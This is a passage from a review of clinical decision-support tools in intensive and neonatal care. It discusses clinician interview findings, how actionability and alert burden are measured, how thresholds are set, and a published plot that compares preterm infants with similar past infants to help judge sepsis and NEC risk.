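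Butler and colleagues provide less evidence about the ICU itself than their recruitment criteria might suggest. They looked for people with at least five years' experience, including in critical care, but only three participants were working in a critical care unit at the time of the interviews. Seven had roles in rapid response or other hospital-wide services, where choosing among many patients is much of the job. Triage matters less to an ICU nurse with one or two patients than to an ICU doctor responsible for 20.

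ICU staff raised a further problem with the level of a score. In *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven doctors, two physician assistants and one nurse at a large Florida hospital and showed them a planned tool that combines the medical record with wearable sensors, cameras and measurements of the room. The tool gives one score for how ill the patient is and another for the risk of delirium, an acute state of confusion. Participants noted that everyone in an ICU is at high risk, so a high score is not very informative. They were more interested in a change in the score and the reasons for it. This agrees with the levelling-off that Eini-Porat and colleagues found at extreme values.

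Other clinicians do not need a detailed explanation of a score because it is only one part of their assessment. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports this view among some clinicians interviewed about CONCERN, a tool that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. One physician called the score an extra data point and a reason to double-check. Clinicians need to know less about a score when their decisions depend less on it, but such a score is also less worth their attention.

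Rahman and colleagues recommend showing a trend over time "instead of a single metric". This advice appears to apply only to the data that accompany an alert, not to summary scores in general. Ten of their 14 participants preferred physiological trends to routine measures such as the length of a patient's stay. One senior doctor in the study was happy for the software to produce a list of patients to see first.

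The interviews support using a single number to direct attention, but give little support to using one alone to choose a treatment. Clinicians also want to see the number's recent change, main causes and certainty, along with some facts about the patient. If the display shows all of this at once, it no longer saves much attention. The usual solution is to put a short summary on the first screen and the details behind a click, as clinicians in Bristol and Florida requested. Jung and colleagues tried this arrangement with four resident doctors and four ICU nurses, in separate groups so that the doctors would not sway the nurses. Both groups liked the first level, which showed certainty and warned of unusual values. The doctors found the second level useful, while the nurses thought it too detailed. The nurses had to go through it as part of the exercise, but at work they could leave it closed.

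The single numbers discussed in these interviews all estimated risk or severity of illness. None of the researchers asked clinicians about the number Güzey and colleagues propose, which is a distance between patients. A clinician can act on a rising risk by going to the bedside, but a distance means little until she knows what happened to the other patient. Clinicians' approval of risk scores therefore doesn't carry over to a distance, and some of their complaints don't either.

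### Options, orders and alerts

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two online group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an ICU in Bristol. Each interview lasted about 35 minutes and used two invented patients as examples. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2026) also reports group interviews with seven ICU clinicians. The two papers have the same ten authors and almost the same themes, so they appear to describe the same interviews and should count as one piece of evidence.

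The Bristol clinicians preferred a system that offered options to one that told them what to do. One doctor was uncomfortable with a system that recommended an action and would rather see the data and decide. A nurse thought that colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". Another doctor said that a system that repeatedly flagged a patient as ready to leave would be trusted less than one that listed the factors in favour of discharge. Clinicians would still have to add information that the software lacked. Participants described standing at the end of the bed to judge how a patient looked and behaved, and said that discharge also depends on finding a suitable bed on a ward with enough staff.

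The doctor who disliked recommendations also pointed out a risk in listing options. If the software offers three, a clinician may stop thinking about a fourth. Advice and information therefore differ less than they first seem to, because choosing what to display also steers the decision.

The Florida clinicians were divided. Some wanted the software to recommend actions and show clinical guidelines, while others, especially the more experienced ones, preferred to see the main risk factors and work out their own plan. Seniority doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the Bristol group had no consultants (senior specialists) and still disliked being given orders. The type of decision may matter more. The Florida tool would prompt staff to reduce noise or protect a patient's sleep, which is easy and unlikely to do harm, whereas discharging a patient too early can send them back to intensive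 care. The senior doctor in Australia who welcomed a list of patients to see would not trust the same software to choose a drug or a dose.

Several studies found that doctors and nurses want different things. In a Florida study, participants agreed that alerts about a patient's surroundings should go to the bedside nurse, who can change those surroundings, while attending physicians wanted to hear only about significant changes that needed immediate attention. This follows from actionability, because the same message can be useful to one person and noise to another. But only one of the ten participants was a nurse, so the plan would shift interruptions to the group that had the least input, and participants said it might create extra work for nursing staff.

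Clinicians disagreed on how many alerts are acceptable. Most of the Florida participants other than attending physicians thought one a day, or one a shift, was about right, and several would accept more false alarms to avoid missing something. One attending said that even one alert per patient per day would be too much. A doctor with 20 patients would get 20 alerts a day, on top of the bedside alarms. Some participants also worried that rules requiring staff to act when a score passes a threshold could lead to unnecessary tests and treatment.

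A physician assistant in Florida said that it is easy to forget updated numbers in the record, but that they think twice when a nurse comes over in person. An alert could therefore work best by starting a conversation, as some participants hoped. It would then take up two people's time, but the alert's designers would not notice the second person's time, and counting clicks would not measure it.

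### From stated preferences to adoption

The studies in Toronto, Bristol, Florida, Australia and Dresden, together with the three critical care staff whom Butler and colleagues interviewed, include about 50 people from intensive care. That is enough to learn why some clinicians distrust a bare number, but not to estimate how many do. A figure such as "ten of 14" counts only those who raised a point in conversation, and the other four may have agreed without mentioning it.

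The participants were also likely more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Several in Florida were already involved in AI research or wanted to be. The four doctors in Dresden belonged to a research group working on the same project, and Rahman and colleagues began recruitment with their own clinical collaborators. This bias should make the praise less convincing and the complaints more convincing. If people who like the idea of clinical AI still find it unappealing to be shown similar patients during an emergency, others probably would too.

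Most of the tools were imaginary or unfinished, so participants could approve them without consequence. A clinician in an interview has up to an hour to consider an explanation, compared with a median of 15 minutes for everything about a patient on the Canadian rounds described earlier. It is easy to ask for causes, trends, certainty and history in an interview. One clinician in the study by Butler and colleagues wanted to understand the score better "in my free time", which is a more realistic guide than those requests to how often anyone would open a detailed explanation during a shift.

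Clinicians' preferences may also differ from what helps them. Butler and colleagues showed some participants comet graphs, in which a longer tail means more observations. The graphs were unpopular, and one physician preferred other charts because they looked more familiar. A two-dimensional plot of patients would be at least as strange at first, so a poor reception in an interview might be weak evidence of its value after a month of practice. Another participant suspected that most clinicians' opinions about displays weren't based on data, and wanted designers to compare displays by their effects on patients.

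Clinicians may not have much choice over adoption. The Florida participants agreed that a hospital mandate would be the most effective way to get the tool widely used, although they expected voluntary use to depend on ease of use and proven benefit. Records of daily use are needed to show whether staff who open the tool because of a mandate also respond to what it displays.

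## Formal analysis: when a prediction can change a decision

A prediction can help a patient only if it leads someone to treat that patient differently. Interviews cannot show how often this would happen, but developers can work out part of the answer on paper by tracing the steps from displaying a prediction to treating the patient and finding where the prediction stops having an effect.

### From the screen to the patient

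*Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) divides the path from using a system to changing a patient's outcome into five steps: a clinician uses the system, receives information from it, changes a decision, alters the patient's care and so changes the outcome. Most uses don't reach the last step, since clinicians read far more results than they act on. Coiera measures the value of information by comparing the expected utility of acting on it with that of proceeding without it, where expected utility is the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Even accurate information has zero value if the decision would be the same without it.

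Coiera's worked example comes from cardiac rehabilitation teams who received computerised feedback on their own care. Out of 1,000 quality indicators, 614 showed a problem. The teams chose to act on 379 of these and carried out changes for 31. Outcomes did not change. Over 90% of the decisions to act were never carried out, so better feedback software would have made little difference.

In *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) apply the chain to intensive care. They argue that the early steps depend on how complex the clinical problem is and the later ones on actionability. They illustrate this with three hypothetical tools for patients who are on a ventilator or may need one.

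One tool recommends ventilator settings after heart surgery to reduce deaths within 90 days. This problem is too complex because the right setting depends on things the record captures poorly, such as the team's tolerance for risk, and because nobody at the bedside can tell whether a change was right when the result is three months away. A better target would be the risk that a patient will need the breathing tube back within a day or two of a standard breathing trial.

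Another tool flags breathing tubes that sit too low on a chest X-ray. This problem is too simple, because staff already spot these tubes within minutes. They have to check each alert but learn nothing new from it, and they can easily see when an alert is wrong. Vinnakota and colleagues call the useful range between these extremes the "goldilocks" zone.

The last tool falls inside that zone but could still fail. It warns that a patient recovering from septic shock will probably need a breathing tube within 48 hours, but the patient looks well when the doctor examines them. Staff already check vital signs every hour, and nothing justifies more breathing support yet, so Vinnakota and colleagues conclude that even a near-perfect model would not be actionable in this case. That seems slightly too strict, because a team that trusted the warning might keep the patient in the unit for another day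 instead of sending them to a ward. Developers should therefore start by naming the decision that a prediction is meant to change.

Vinnakota and colleagues turn the argument into six questions for a development team:

1. Can the team state one clinical decision, and how to measure its success, in a sentence?
2. Can it measure that success reliably and soon enough to judge the decision?
3. Is the problem uncertain enough for clinicians to need help, and structured enough for software to provide it?
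4. Is there a definite action, available in time, that could plausibly improve the outcome?
5. Would alerts prompt actions that staff would not have taken anyway?
6. Will the rate of alerts that need no action stay below what the unit tolerates?

A project passes only if all six answers are yes. The checklist comes from a perspective article, which reports no test of whether teams that use it choose better projects. The fifth question is probably the hardest to answer from old records, because the records show what staff ordered and when, but rarely what the staff already suspected.

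### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

Even a perfect forecast can be a poor guide to treatment. Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* for a simplified model in which every hidden cause and every outcome is either good or bad. They distinguish a measurement's prediction value, which is how well it forecasts the outcome, from its action value, which is how much people benefit when someone uses it to choose an action, minus the cost of acting. They show that knowing the outcome in advance has the highest possible action value only if a single action would fix every bad outcome.

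Their two-cause example can be adapted to a patient in shock. Suppose patients do well only if they have enough fluid in the circulation and enough tone in their blood vessels, and each is independently lacking in 25% of patients. A doctor can correct one of the two. A good outcome is worth 1, and giving a treatment subtracts 0.3. Out of 100 untreated patients, about 44 will do badly: 19 lack only fluid, 19 lack only tone and 6 lack both.

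A perfect risk score identifies all 44 patients who will have bad outcomes, but not the cause. If the doctor gives fluid to all of them, 19 recover, and the net gain is 5.6 after subtracting the burden of treating 44 patients. A test that identifies only the patients who lack nothing but fluid misses more than half of the bad outcomes, but it achieves the same 19 recoveries by treating only 19 patients, for a net gain of 13.1. Simply measuring fluid status gives a net gain of 11.3.

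The theorem assumes that the planner knows how causes produce outcomes, which is seldom true in intensive care. It also concerns the choice among treatments. Examining the patient, by contrast, is reasonable for everyone at high risk and can supply the missing diagnosis. Clinicians likewise told interviewers that single scores were more useful for deciding whom to see than for deciding what treatment to give.

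### Uncertainty as a measure of actionability

Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, propose a way to measure actionability early in a model's development. They argue that clinicians value a model that makes them less uncertain, and they measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th possibility. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss carries one bit.

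A doctor seeing a patient with a fever might give pneumonia a probability of 0.5, an abdominal infection 0.3 and a drug reaction 0.2. The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585 for three possibilities. If a model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.884 bits. The model's actionability for this patient is the difference, 0.60 bits. Developers would average this difference over many test cases, taking the "clinician alone" probabilities from doctors who had judged the same cases.

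A second version of the measure applies to treatment and uses the entropy of what happens to the patient next. Suppose 90% of patients recover on one antibiotic and 60% on another, and doctors are evenly split between them. Overall, 75% of patients recover, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. A model that always recommends the better drug raises recovery to 90% and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. But a treatment that only 10% of patients survived would also have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because entropy depends on how predictable the outcome is, regardless of whether it is good.

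The diagnostic version has a similar weakness. If the feverish patient actually has a drug reaction, the model has cut the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.05, yet its score is still 0.60 bits. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be "confidently wrong", and that a model that always assigns 100% to a single diagnosis would look the most actionable. A standard alternative is the logarithmic score, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the true diagnosis. Lower scores are better, and in this example the score rises from 2.3 to 4.3.

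Uncertainty can also fall without changing the treatment. Suppose both infections call for the same broad antibiotic, and the doctor would start it whether the combined probability of infection is 80% or 95%. The model has removed 0.60 bits of uncertainty, but the information has no value by Coiera's definition.

The most serious problem for an ICU is that a useful warning often makes clinicians less certain. If a team puts the chance of internal bleeding at 2% and a model correctly raises it to 20%, the entropy of that question rises from 0.14 to 0.72 bits. Ehrmann and colleagues recognise this exception for screening models. In intensive care it seems more like the typical case, because the surprising warnings that clinicians say they value are the ones that make a confident team less certain.

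Ehrmann and colleagues intend the measure as an early filter for developers to use before checking calibration (whether events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time). Checking calibration first makes more sense, since a drop in uncertainty means little until the probabilities are known to be right. Ehrmann and colleagues prefer net benefit for the final judgement, which accounts for the harm of false alarms.

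### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose that an event follows 2% of assessments, and that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 assessments, 20 precede an event, and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 14%. In general,

PPV = *s* × *r* / [*s* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)],

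where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *r* is the event rate. The low event rate does most of the damage. If 20% of assessments preceded an event, the same model would have a PPV of 67%.

The number of alerts also depends on how often the model runs. A 20-bed unit that ran this model once a day would get about two alerts a day. If it ran the model every hour and the rates stayed the same, it would get 55 a day.

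The most commonly reported measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), reflects none of this. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who will have the event above a random patient who will not, so it does not depend on the event rate. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends measuring a score's benefit by its sensitivity, and its burden by the PPV, the rate of alerts and the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one true case. In the example above, that number is about seven.

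*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) evaluates a model at an event rate of 2.8%. The model has a respectable AUROC of 0.79, but at the chosen threshold it detects 26.6% of deteriorations, and three of every four alerts are false. Lowering the threshold would detect more deteriorations but increase the share of alerts that are false.

Net benefit puts both kinds of result on one scale:

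net benefit = *TP*/*n* − (*FP*/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false alerts among *n* assessments, and *t* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act. For a cheap response such as a bedside check, *t* might be 10%. The 114 alerts then have a net benefit of 0.005, equivalent to five extra true cases per 1,000 assessments at no cost. For a riskier response with *t* at 20%, the net benefit is −0.009, and staff would do better to ignore the alerts. The break-even point is 14%, the same as the PPV. Whether an alert is worth having therefore depends on what staff are supposed to do about it.

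Averages can also hide how many extra alarms it takes to catch the last few cases. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares two versions of an alert rule on a 24-bed ward for older patients. Every ten days, the more sensitive version would catch about one more event but raise 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

### Setting the threshold from the workload

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for ICU software that compares clinical notes with physiology, would have the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Developers often choose a threshold by a statistical rule instead and leave staff to cope with the alerts. In the paper's example, the software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, which makes 120 assessments. The team accepts at most two alerts a day for the whole unit, and at least one in three alerts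 must be actionable. The software may therefore flag no more than 1.7% of assessments.

This budget is demanding. If 2% of those 120 daily assessments preceded an event, there would be 2.4 events to catch each day, and a model that only just met both conditions would catch 28% of them. To catch 80% at the same PPV, the unit would have to accept nearly six alerts a day.

*Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a workload limit on the records of 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital. The model, VC-MAES, gives patients on general wards a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to the ICU. Jang and colleagues treated 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days as tolerable and chose a cutoff that stayed within that range and had a specificity above 95%. They compared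 it with the cutoffs given by two statistical rules: Youden's index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV.

| Rule for the cutoff | Cutoff | Sensitivity | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Workload limit | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
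| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

Compared with Youden's index, the workload limit reduces alarms by two-thirds, but it also lowers sensitivity by a quarter and shortens the warning time by 36 minutes. That may be a good trade-off, but the study could not show whether staff would cope better or patients would benefit. It counted at most one alarm per patient per day, so staff would hear more alarms in a hospital that did not silence repeats. Six of the twelve authors work for AITRICS, the company behind the score, and have an interest in showing that it can be used with a tolerable alarm rate.

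The tolerable range needs better support. Jang and colleagues cite three earlier papers for it, but one is the San Francisco count of bedside alarms described earlier, which measured how many alarms staff received, not how many they could handle. The lower end has some precedent. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* reports that Kaiser Permanente hospitals chose a threshold that produced 2.8 alerts per 100 patients per day.

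An ICU could use the same method but would need its own range and outcome, since its patients are already in intensive care. The children in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* had 504 critical deteriorations in 60,251 patient-days, or fewer than one per 100 patient-days. If a similar unit set a model to raise ten alerts per 100 patient-days, more than 90% of the alerts would be false even if the model caught every deterioration, with one alert for each.

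Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, prove that matching alerts to capacity is not always best either. In hospital terms, their example has 100 patients, a 10% chance that staff will review any one of them unprompted, a 60% chance after an alert, and time for 20 reviews. Alerts for the 20 patients at highest risk would lead to 20 reviews on average, including unprompted ones. Alerts for the top 30 slightly raise the expected number of reviewed patients who need care, from 14.0 to 14.2, because they replace some of the unprompted reviews of low-risk patients.

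The effects were larger in their simulation of sepsis alerts, which used data from eight hospitals in New York. Commonly used thresholds gave up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold, and a model with an AUROC of 0.806 outperformed one with 0.826 by as much as 22.8% when each used its best threshold. Their basic model assumes that staff respond to alerts at the same rate however many they receive, so it leaves out alert fatigue. This omission matters a great deal in an ICU, and it greatly weakens the case for deliberately sending more alerts than staff can answer.

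Adjusting a threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing another, whereas a better system can reduce both. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of 100 ICU stays hour by hour to ICUGuardian, an assistant built on a large language model. It keeps a running memory of each patient and withholds repeat alerts about the same problem. ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of major treatments, such as starting a vasopressor, with 271 alerts. The same language model without that memory and alert control anticipated 41.0% with 876 alerts.

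Even so, 271 alerts over 317.5 patient-days is 0.85 per patient per day, or about 17 a day in a 20-bed unit. Yang and colleagues chose stays with many events, so an ordinary unit might see fewer. A nurse with one patient could probably tolerate 0.85 alerts a day, but a doctor responsible for all 20 patients might not tolerate 17.

### Early enough to act on, late enough to believe

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. It has to be long enough for staff to notice the alert, decide what to do and do it, and for the treatment to work. If a warning comes too early, the patient still looks well, and staff have no reason to believe it or no way to act on it. The prediction horizons that clinicians asked for in interviews also depended on what they could act on.

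The organisers of an international competition in 2019 built both limits into a scoring rule. Under this rule, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), a model earned points for predicting sepsis between 12 hours before onset and 3 hours after it, with the most points at 6 hours before. It lost a few points for earlier warnings and for false alarms, and increasingly more for failing to predict sepsis as onset approached and passed. Model rankings by this rule and by AUROC were similar but not identical at the two hospital systems that supplied training data. At a third, which supplied none, the two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

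The competition defined onset as the time when organ function worsened or when clinicians first suspected infection, whichever came first. An order for antibiotics or blood cultures marked the suspicion. When suspicion came first, a model could earn points for an alert up to three hours after staff had begun to act. Lead time before onset is easy to compute from records, but an alert gives clinicians new information only if it comes before they suspect infection themselves.

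Yang and colleagues asked three ICU doctors to judge the timing of 46 ICUGuardian alerts, each paired with the time treatment began. The doctors saw only the records available at each moment and did not know which time came from the software. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 was acceptable, alerts up to 6 hours before treatment averaged 3.90. The average fell to 3.82 at 6 to 9 hours, 3.53 at 9 to 12 hours and 2.73 beyond 12 hours.

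This agrees well with the competition's window, although only five alerts fell beyond 12 hours. The exercise also included only alerts about patients who received the treatment, so the ratings give little indication of how doctors would respond to alerts about patients who didn't. In the full replay, 128 of the 271 treatment alerts were about patients who never received that treatment during their stay.

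### Ruling tools out before a trial

A development team can reject some tools without a trial. A warning cannot help if it arrives too late for treatment or if staff would do the same thing without it. The team can also reject a model that cannot reach the PPV a unit requires at that unit's own event rate.

Models that pass these tests can still differ widely in how many patients they help. In the earlier example, 16 of the 114 alerts were true. If staff had already recognised half of the true cases, acted on half of the rest and helped a quarter of the patients they acted on, one patient would benefit. If staff had missed three-quarters of the true cases, acted on every alert for those cases and helped half of the patients, six would benefit. The model's accuracy is the same in both scenarios. Only studies of clinicians at work can show how many cases staff miss, how often they act on alerts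 and how often acting helps. Yang and colleagues' study could not show this because it replayed the records of patients who had already been treated, so no alert could change their care.

Trials also have to count what staff do about the 98 false alerts, including unnecessary tests and antibiotics. A correct early decision can still be carried out badly. Vinnakota and colleagues point out that two doctors who both decide to increase a patient's breathing support may choose different settings and recheck the patient at different times. They propose pairing decision support with closed-loop devices that adjust a treatment towards a target the clinician sets, which would leave busy staff with fewer steps to carry out.

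## One published design: a single distance and a plot of similar infants

Neonatal units often have to decide whether to give antibiotics to a preterm infant who may have a dangerous infection, before laboratory tests can confirm it. Güzey and colleagues designed their plot for this decision. Because a treatment exists and has to start early, this is a good problem for decision support by most of the formal criteria above.

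The design covers two illnesses, late-onset sepsis and necrotising enterocolitis (NEC). Late-onset sepsis begins after the third day of life, and its clear signs often appear only when the infant is already very ill. Blood cultures are slow and can miss an infection or falsely indicate one. NEC is a sudden inflammation in which parts of the bowel die. Lin, Salleb-Aouissi and Hooven (2022), in *Interpretable prediction of necrotizing enterocolitis from machine learning analysis of premature infant*, write that it affects up to 15% of infants who weigh less than 1,500 grams at birth. Kausch, Vesoulis and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis*, more recently found a lower rate. Among 3,914 such infants in four American units, 5% had NEC and 13% had late-onset sepsis. About 6% of the infants with neither illness died, compared with 17% of those with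 sepsis alone and 22% of those with NEC alone. The ill infants were also born earlier, which may explain part of the difference.

Both illnesses change heart rate and blood oxygen in similar ways before diagnosis, so one model can detect both. Kausch and colleagues had trained a score only on sepsis, and it also predicted NEC, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.80 for sepsis. The HeRO score, an older index tested in a randomised trial, relies on the same changes in heart rate.

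If clinicians trust a model for these illnesses, they will start treatment late when it misses an infection and give a healthy infant unnecessary antibiotics when it raises a false alarm. Unnecessary antibiotics can encourage resistant bacteria. Güzey and colleagues wanted to give clinicians a way to notice either error in the infant they are treating.

### Why maturity changes what is normal

The autonomic nervous system adjusts heart rate and breathing without conscious effort. According to *Autonomic nervous system maturation in preterm neonates*, it needs at least 37 weeks in the womb to mature. Even a healthy infant born at 28 weeks has a heart rate that varies less from beat to beat than a full-term infant's and sometimes drops suddenly. Infection has much the same effects, so a clinician who sees a heart rate with little variation and occasional drops has to work out whether the infant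 is ill or just immature.

Güzey and colleagues separate static features from dynamic ones. Static features describe who the patient is, such as sex or gestational age (the length of the pregnancy at birth). Dynamic features describe present physiology, such as heart rate. The idea is to find past infants who match the current one on static features and then compare their dynamic features. If a heart-rate pattern looks alarming but healthy infants of the same maturity had it too, the clinician has a reason to doubt the alarm.

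Neonatologists often compare an infant with similar infants they remember. The clinicians on the team reviewed several standard methods for explaining single predictions and recommended comparing similar infants instead. Their preference is some evidence of demand, although they were helping to design the system and two of them are among the paper's four authors.

The team matched infants on gestational age, postnatal age (time since birth), current weight and sex. The evidence for the two ages is good. Joshi, Kommers and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Modeling of Heart Rate Variability to Unravel the Factors Affecting Autonomic*, analysed 957 recording sessions from 66 preterm infants and found that gestational age and postmenstrual age (gestational age plus time since birth) had the largest influence on heart-rate variability. Sugino, Kuboi and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Trajectories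 of Autonomic Maturation in Preterm Infants Using Serial 24-Hour Heart*, analysed 879 day-long recordings from 50 infants and similarly found that variability rose with postmenstrual age. From a postmenstrual age of about 33 weeks, infants born at 32 weeks or later had higher variability than more premature infants of the same postmenstrual age.

The evidence for matching infants on weight or sex is weaker. Joshi and colleagues found no apparent effect of birth weight or sex, and Sugino and colleagues found no independent association with weight relative to age. But other results suggest that sex matters. *Feasibility of Spectral Analysis as a Tool in Nursing Research to Quantify* reports that one component of variability was higher in girls than in boys in a small preterm sample. *Effect of Fetal Sex on Maternal and Obstetric Outcomes* cites a study of 3,835 pregnancies in which heart-rate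 patterns suggested that female fetuses mature earlier. Matching on sex is therefore defensible, but less clearly needed than matching on age.

The team also left out breathing support, which may matter more than sex. Sugino and colleagues found lower variability on two measures in infants with a breathing tube. Kausch and colleagues report that in an earlier study of theirs, models based on heart rate and oxygen worked better for infants who were not on a ventilator, because part of the signal comes from pauses in breathing, which a ventilator prevents. An infant on a ventilator and one breathing unaided can be close neighbours in this design and still have quite different normal readings.

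### Forty-eight infants and two classifiers

The team used recordings made in the NICU of Trakya University Hospital between February and October 2017. All the infants were born at 32 weeks or earlier. The team excluded infants who had congenital abnormalities or heart disease, or who were receiving drugs to strengthen the heartbeat. The data came from a pulse oximeter, a sensor that reads heart rate and blood oxygen through the skin, which took one reading a second. The team used two hours of data a day, one from the late morning and one from the late afternoon, when nobody was handling the infants.

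Of the 24 ill infants, 7 had sepsis confirmed by blood culture, 8 had sepsis that doctors diagnosed from clinical signs and blood markers despite a negative culture, and 9 had NEC. For each, the team looked for a healthy infant of similar gestational age, postnatal age, birth weight, current weight and sex, and took a day with clean recordings and no illness in the three days before or after.

The two most important dynamic features are the cross-correlation of heart rate and blood oxygen, and the sample asymmetry of heart rate. The cross-correlation is high when heart rate and blood oxygen rise and fall together. Both drop when an immature or ill infant stops breathing for a few seconds, so frequent pauses in breathing raise the cross-correlation. A healthy infant's heart speeds up and slows down to a similar extent, but a sick infant's heart speeds up less often and briefly slows more often,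 which makes the distribution of heart rates lopsided and raises the sample asymmetry.

Güzey and colleagues started with 12 features and dropped three that overlapped with others. They then trained two classifiers on 70% of the infants and tested them on the rest. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, while a support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The published percentages match a test set of 14 infants, 7 ill and 7 healthy:

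| Classifier | Accuracy | Ill infants recognised | Healthy infants recognised | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86% (12 of 14) | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.94 |
| Support vector machine | 79% (11 of 14) | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.96 |

The difference in accuracy comes from one infant. Seven ill and seven healthy infants make 49 pairs of one ill and one healthy infant, and the two AUROC values correspond to ranking 46 and 47 of them correctly. A 95% confidence interval for the 86% accuracy runs from about 57% to 98%, so the figures show little more than that the classifiers did better than chance.

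Before looking at individual infants, the team checked whether the classifiers' general behaviour made medical sense. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much performance fell. Both classifiers relied most on cross-correlation, sample asymmetry and weight. The team also plotted how predicted risk changed with each dynamic feature. Risk rose with cross-correlation and asymmetry, as expected. It also rose with average blood oxygen, even though oxygen tends to fall in sick infants. This was probably because the sick infants were receiving extra oxygen as treatment.

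The classifier learned the effect of treatment, which is the same kind of error as in the pneumonia model that classed patients with asthma as low-risk. Güzey and colleagues noticed the error and recommended taking it into account in future versions, but still judged the classifiers' overall logic reliable because the feature had little influence. That is a reasonable reading of the importance scores, but an infant who is ill but not yet on extra oxygen would still get a slightly lower risk for the wrong reason.

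A larger study gives some support for treating static features separately. *Cardiorespiratory signature of neonatal sepsis*, which used data from three NICUs, reports that adding demographic features made models better overall at distinguishing septic infants from others, but less responsive to changes in risk. Because static features hardly change from day to day, they can help identify which infants are at risk but not when one falls ill. Güzey's classifiers combine static and changing features, and only the plot separates them.

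### Four features in one number

To find similar infants, the team needed a distance that could combine weeks, grams and days with a category such as sex. They used a method from Gower (1971), *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, which defines a similarity between 0 and 1. The software package they used returns 1 minus that similarity (van der Loo, 2024, *Introduction to the gower package*), so a distance of 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible.

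For a numerical feature, the difference between two infants is

*δ* = |*x* − *y*| / range,

where *x* and *y* are the two values and the range is the largest value in the sample minus the smallest. For sex, *δ* is 0 if the infants match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the weighted average

*d* = (*w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + *w*₃*δ*₃ + *w*₄*δ*₄) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄).

The team gave gestational age, body weight and postnatal age a weight *w* of 2 each and sex a weight of 1, for a total of 7.

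In the study, gestational age ran from 24 to 32 weeks, a range of 8 weeks. Current weight ran from 525 to 1,800 grams, a range of 1,275 grams. Postnatal age ran from 4 to 40. The paper gives the unit as weeks, but the median current weight was only about 95 grams above the median birth weight, so the unit must be days. The mistake doesn't affect the distance because dividing by the range removes the unit.

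Two infants of the same sex might compare like this:

| Feature | Difference | Share of range (*δ*) | Weight (*w*) | *w* × *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age | 1 week | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Current weight | 127.5 g | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Postnatal age | 9 days | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sex | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.95, and 0.95 / 7 = 0.136. If one infant were a boy and the other a girl, the sum would be 1.95 and the distance 0.279, about twice as large. A sex mismatch always adds 1/7, or 0.143, which is as much as a gap of four weeks in gestational age, 638 grams in weight or 18 days in postnatal age.

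Güzey and colleagues call the space of these four features a "latent space". In machine learning, the term usually means a compressed representation that a model has learned. These features are ordinary entries in the record, which makes the distance much easier to explain to a clinician.

### The plot

For each infant, the software finds the ten nearest others and draws two scatterplots, one for cross-correlation and one for sample asymmetry. The horizontal axis shows distance from that infant, and the vertical axis shows the vital-sign feature. The infant is a red dot, neighbours who had sepsis or NEC are violet, and those who had neither are green. The team drew a grey horizontal line by hand, roughly where the dots changed from violet to green. A clinician checks which side of the line the red dot is on and how close it is.

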